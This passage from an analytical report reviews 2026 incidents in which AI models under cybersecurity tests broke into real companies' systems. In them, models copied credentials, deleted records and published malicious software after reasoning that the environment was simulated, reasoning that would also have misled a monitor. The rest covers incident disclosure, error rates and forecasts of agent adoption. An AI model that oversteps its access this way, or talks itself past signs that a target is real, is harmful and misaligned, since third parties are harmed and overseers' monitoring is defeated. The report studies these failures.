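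### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

The most serious confirmed cases happened during safety tests. Before releasing a model, AI companies check how well it could carry out a cyberattack. They give it a fictional target on a network that is supposed to be closed off and ask it to find hidden information. In 2026, models from several companies reached real organisations' systems during such tests.

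Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and in September the company added a fourth, from January. All four involved tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could search. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human input between actions and without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models.

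In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic compared how the models had responded to signs that the systems were real:

| Model | Response to the evidence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Identified the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the fictional target's name | Copied user data and credentials from the company and deleted records |
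| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing the environment as a simulation | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped after later evidence corrected it | Broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task |

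The misconfiguration made these incidents possible, but it doesn't fully explain them. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then treated the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier conversation were much more likely to identify the system as real.

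Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model may have stopped by luck in the original incident, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

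In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models also showed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it panicked. The agent's text was wrong about the rollback and may also have been wrong about the cause of the deletion.

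Nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

Anthropic could notify the victims and help them repair their systems, but nobody can undo the copying of private data. PyPI, the public software package library that Mythos 5 used, removed the malicious software after about an hour, which limited its reach. Outsiders cannot easily put a monetary value on the harm to each organisation.

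Anthropic found that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents from the July report. However, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it made the same mistake as the model, concluding from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

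Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models retrieved no information. Google said the models ended each intrusion after determining that the system belonged to a real company.

Irregular's tests come close to a natural experiment, because models from different companies had much the same unintended access. The reported harm ranged from nothing retrieved to deleted records, which suggests that a model's behaviour can affect the harm even when the access is the same. But the tasks differed, and each company reported on its own models. One supplier's error also exposed several AI companies at once, and copies of one model can cause the same kind of shared failure.

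Such behaviour can occur without a misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Some targeted real people, though the institute knows of no resulting harm.

### Autonomy, access and recoverability compared

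We can compare the causes by asking what would have happened if one thing had been different. The answers for these cases are judgements, some less certain than others.

| Case | A person had to approve the harmful action | The agent had narrower access | Someone could quickly undo the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably no deletion | Damage only to a test copy | The data came back, despite the agent's advice |
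| PocketOS | No deletion, if the person read the command | Damage only to the test system | A short outage instead of 30 hours |
| Amazon | Perhaps no interruption | No interruption, on Amazon's account | Perhaps a shorter interruption |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Unclear, because the cause is disputed | Unclear | No need to edit the season again |
| Anthropic's tests | Impractical over runs of 10 to 34 hours | No intrusions | No help with data already copied |

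In hindsight, narrower access tends to look like the best remedy, because an agent can't damage something it can't reach. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated. But it is harder to know which permissions are excessive before an incident happens.

Human approval seems to be a weaker safeguard than the table suggests, because testers in Anthropic's permission experiment accepted many dangerous commands. If Crane had been approving actions for an hour, he might well have accepted a command to delete what looked like a test volume. Autonomy still matters, because when an agent works alone, nobody has even this imperfect chance to refuse a command.

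A quick undo has an advantage over both because it doesn't limit what the agent can do. It worked for Replit's customer, and its absence accounts for most of the harm at PocketOS and probably all of the delay to the television series. Of the four parts of stakes, reversibility therefore best separates the deletions that did little harm from those that did a lot. An undo doesn't help with disclosures, so an organisation whose agent handles private data has to rely mainly on limiting access.

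Li and colleagues' counts are a misleading guide to which failures do the most damage. In their largest category, an outside tool fails to do what the agent asked, which usually wastes time but can't delete much. In the PocketOS case, the tool did exactly what the agent asked. The most damaging faults in these incidents were permissions and delete commands that worked correctly, and developers may not report such faults until an agent makes a bad decision.

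### Why the incidents don't give an error rate

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents fail, because no public register records the uneventful runs. Coding agents edit live systems every day without making the news, so three database deletions could come from a thousand runs or from a hundred million.

The cybersecurity tests are a partial exception. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were repeats of the same test, and the model may never have got online in many of the runs reviewed. The institute's rate, 19 instances in 122 attempts, is thousands of times higher. Both rates come from models that had instructions to attack something and no filters to stop them, so neither is a reasonable estimate for an agent that issues refunds.

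Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In the second stage of that search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and could have missed cases where the agent's reasoning misled it, as it had misled the monitor. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. That is much less serious than a break-in, but it shows that more incidents can become public after a company has searched its own records.

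Companies also choose what to disclose. Google knew about its three incidents in July but disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison. It explained that the models had caused no harm and had stopped by themselves. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without the records. The Replit and PocketOS cases became known because customers complained on social media, and Amazon gave its account of the Kiro interruption in response to a newspaper.

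Incident reports favour sudden, spectacular failures. A deleted database is obvious within minutes and makes a good headline. An agent that overpays every refund by $10 for months is harder to notice and less newsworthy, and the shop may never connect the loss to the agent. Slow errors like this could cost more in total than all the deletions, but they are unlikely to appear in incident reports.

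## What forecasts say about wider and less supervised use

Forecasts about AI agents often fail to separate four quantities: what agents can do, how many agents people deploy, how much autonomy the agents get, and how much harm results. These can change at different speeds. If the refund agent makes fewer mistakes with a better model, the shop's losses fall even if the number of refunds stays the same. If the shop then removes its approval step, losses may rise again with no change in the model. Forecasters have published a lot about capability and deployment, but very few checkable forecasts of autonomy or harm.

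### Faster progress in capability

The best outside evidence on the current speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

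The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other companies' models are included, possibly because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low and so exaggerated the later gains.

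METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, progress could compound, because each better model would help build the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and linked it to models that reason before answering.

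Agents already do best on well-specified tasks. Faster progress on those tasks doesn't mean equally fast progress on less clearly specified work, such as deciding when a loyal customer deserves an exception to the refund policy.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

Recent forecasts of AI capability were mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

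| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
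| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though the result awaits formal validation |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

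Forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. The most relevant measure for agents is the time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, and most forecasters misjudged it by about eight months. Todd expected it to reach six hours by the end of 2026, which still looks about right.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, including some of his own, so the sample isn't neutral. Many of the measures are also tests with clear answers, where progress has been fastest. His explanation for the errors is still convincing. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who had learned from this would now expect faster progress, so it is risky to assume that the next forecasts will also be too low.

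Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. At 75%, changes that take nine months in the scenario would take a year.

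*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher on company leaders. It grades as missed a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true. But under hit-or-miss grading, a forecast that comes true a year late gets the same grade as one that never comes true, and a company deciding whether to prepare for agents needs to know the difference.

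### Hardware for many more agents

Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6 times, Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models.

The two rates differ because memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, can limit an agent. To produce each token, a chip must read the model and the agent's stored history from memory. Agents often have long histories, so newer chips with faster memory can run many more agents than the chips' arithmetic speed suggests. Li's figures imply that a given amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

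Much more hardware for running agents is on the way. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory chip shipments to estimate how many agents the hardware produced by the end of 2027 could run. With today's most capable models, agents running day and night could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

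Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough paying work for all these agents. If a fifth of the new computing power served customers at today's prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue instead kept growing fivefold a year, which would already be extraordinary, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Then either prices would have to fall a long way, or much of the hardware would do something other than paid agent work.

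### Gartner's predictions

Many of the most quoted forecasts of how companies will use agents come from Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. The only survey data in the announcement come from a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The poll didn't measure how many projects were failing, so the 40% figure appears to be the analysts' judgement.

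A 40% cancellation rate wouldn't be unusually high. In *The GenAI Divide*, only about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot put a tool into production. Gartner also argued in 2025 that models weren't capable enough to pursue complex business goals alone, which is much less true of the models available now. Agent use can grow despite many cancellations. If companies start 100 projects one year and 300 the next, and cancel 40% of each group, the number of surviving projects rises from 60 to 180.

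In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the same announcement, Gartner wrote "up to 40%", which any lower number would satisfy. Two months earlier, it had predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The new forecast gave a higher percentage and a target date at least a year sooner, and the slight difference in wording hardly explains the change.

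The deadline for that prediction is this month, but there seems to be no reliable count to check it against. A count would need a clear test for what makes a feature an agent. Gartner warned of "agent washing", in which companies relabel chatbots and other older products as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. The prediction could therefore be right if every product labeled an agent is counted, but wrong under a stricter test. *AI Agents Now Power 80% of Enterprise Apps* (Blake, 2026) gives twice Gartner's figure in its title but cites the 40% prediction in its main points.

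Gartner (2026) predicted in April that the average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner gave no method in the announcement. The number may not be hard to reach if "agent" is defined loosely enough, since Cisco gave 90,000 employees an agent in a single launch. But the number of agents is a poor guide to risk if an assistant that drafts emails counts the same as an agent that makes payments.

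The April announcement also lists six steps for controlling the spread of agents and directs clients to Gartner's reports. Forecasts of rapid growth and of failure both give companies a reason to buy advice. Gartner's predictions could still be right, but they deserve much less weight than Epoch AI's because Gartner hasn't published its method, while Epoch AI shows how it calculated its estimates from hardware figures.

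In July, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one, but fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive.

### Forecasts of autonomy and harm

Forecasts of autonomy are rare, but Gartner's June 2025 announcement also predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024. Nobody counts work decisions, and the share depends on how finely you divide the work. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code users made only about 20% of execution decisions, so agents in that setting may already be far above 15%. The share is much lower if only decisions about what to do and when to stop count.

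Autonomy is hard to predict because a few people can change it quickly. In August, Anthropic moved many Claude Code users from manual approval to automatic checks by changing a default setting. In the same month, more of the companies in VentureBeat's survey expected to keep human approval. If there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can already handle more autonomy than they are given, autonomy could also rise quickly without better models.

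Forecasts of harm are even scarcer. According to the Chinese-language TMTPost article *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势*, Gartner expects that by 2028, 25% of companies' security breaches will be traceable to the abuse of AI agents. Because this is a share, the forecast could come true even if the total number of breaches falls. It also seems to cover mainly misuse, so it would leave out ordinary mistakes such as overpaid refunds.

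Greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, so crossing it is a reason to prepare but doesn't show that harm has occurred.

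### What will set the pace

Researchers who agree that AI is improving quickly still disagree about how soon it will change most work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace, because they change more slowly than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

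Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't get new treatments much sooner unless testing changes too. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent and want research on removing them safely. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own early tests, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

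Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies hold the opposite view and expect superintelligence to remove such bottlenecks. A more modest case for rapid change is that agents can do some of the work that slows organisations down, such as replacing old software. Agents rewrote Bun in 11 days, a job Sumner's team would never have done by hand. Competition may also leave companies little choice, because a shop whose rivals handle refunds for a tenth of the cost can't spend five years deciding whether to use agents.

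In October, *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) reported a Gartner survey in which only 4% of technology leaders had plans in place to adapt jobs to working with agents. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) covered another Gartner report, in which just 3% of organisations said AI had met their goals for productivity and savings. These figures are very low, even if Gartner has an interest in finding customers who need help.

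But some adoption is extremely fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured use by the company's researchers at the prices customers would pay. Doubling every month would multiply use about 4,000 times in a year, so that pace can't last long. Still, it shows how fast use can grow where people know the tools well, have plenty of computing power and can check the results.

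Todd's table contains evidence for both sides. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, but there were no large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters had predicted. Both can be true because $100 billion in revenue is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. So far, Kapoor and colleagues seem to be right about the economy as a whole, while capability and competition explain more of what has happened in software.

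A better test of how much the need for organisational change slows adoption would be to follow organisations that have access to the same models. OpenAI's staff use Codex far more intensively than its business customers do. The effect is small if those customers catch up within months, but large if they remain far behind for years despite better models. Competition could also push companies to remove human checks before they have replacements, and autonomy would then rise faster than the agents' reliability justifies.

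### Will law, medicine and finance follow software?

Better models may not be enough to spread agents from software to law, medicine and finance, because checking the work can take almost as long as doing it. In the earlier example of the contract summary, even a perfect agent would only cut the time from 30 minutes to 25 if a person still checked every summary in full. In the refund example, a perfect agent would cut the time from five minutes to one.

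If a person needs h minutes to do the work and v minutes to check it, even a perfect agent saves at most 1 − v/h of the time. That is 80% for the refund and 17% for the contract. Fields where checking is slow will therefore follow software in adopting agents widely only if checking becomes faster or people do less of it.

A large firm could check a sample instead. As with the refunds in the discussion of controlled tests, a firm that checked 230 randomly chosen summaries and found no mistakes could be 90% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. At 25 minutes each, the checks would take about 96 hours, so a firm that produces 10,000 summaries would save most of the 5,000 hours needed to write them by hand. A firm with 300 summaries would have to check most of them and would save little. Sampling also misses errors in the summaries that aren't checked, so it is better suited to work where errors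 are small and reversible than to diagnoses.

These fields will probably adopt agents unevenly. Software can quickly confirm that a court case exists or that two sets of accounts match. Establishing that a contract protects a client, or that a patient doesn't need a scan, takes far more work, and the answer may not be clear for years. Rules also slow adoption, such as the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues mention. They think preserving the status quo for its own sake can block useful change, but a rule that makes a professional take responsibility for an agent's work may be the only reason anyone checks it carefully.

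### A projection of errors

Suppose agents take 1 million actions in a year and get 1% of them wrong, making 10,000 errors. The next year, the number of actions grows 4.6 times, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of capacity, and the error rate halves. Agents then take 4.6 million actions and make 23,000 errors, 2.3 times as many as before. The error rate would have to fall by 78% to keep the number of errors the same.

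The number of irreversible errors depends on the kind of work agents do. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If errors are as common among these as among other actions, there are 80 irreversible errors in the first year. The table shows the number in the second year for different shares of irreversible actions.

| Irreversible share of actions in year two | Irreversible errors | Compared with year one |
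|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 46 | 0.6 times |
| 0.35% | About 80 | No change |
| 0.4% | 92 | 1.15 times |
| 0.8% | 184 | 2.3 times |
| 1.6% | 368 | 4.6 times |

If agents move from editing code to sending emails and making payments, the irreversible share could easily double, which would cancel the benefit of the lower error rate. If most of the growth is in coding, the share could fall by half, and irreversible errors would rise only slightly. The total also leaves out the benefits. Correct actions would also grow 4.6 times, with about half as many errors for each useful action. An individual shop might be happy with that, even as the number of customers with a wrong refund across all shops more than doubled.

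The weakest assumption is that actions grow as fast as capacity, the amount of agent work that chips could do. Some chips will sit idle, train new models or run ordinary chatbots. Output also depends largely on how much text each request contains. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with the same model.

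Use can also grow faster than capacity for a while if there are spare chips. The same article estimates that capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length, while the number of tokens people use grows roughly tenfold. If actions grew tenfold and the error rate halved, there would be five times as many errors. But tokens don't measure actions either, because an agent that reasons for longer before it issues a refund uses more tokens to make the same payment. It may also make fewer mistakes.

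Companies could also use some of the extra capacity to have agents check other agents' work. If half of it goes to checking, actions grow only 2.3 times, and at the lower error rate there are 11,500 errors. If the checkers catch half of them in time, 5,750 remain, fewer than the 10,000 in the first year. This works only if the checkers don't make the same mistakes as the agents, and if they check irreversible actions before the agents take them.
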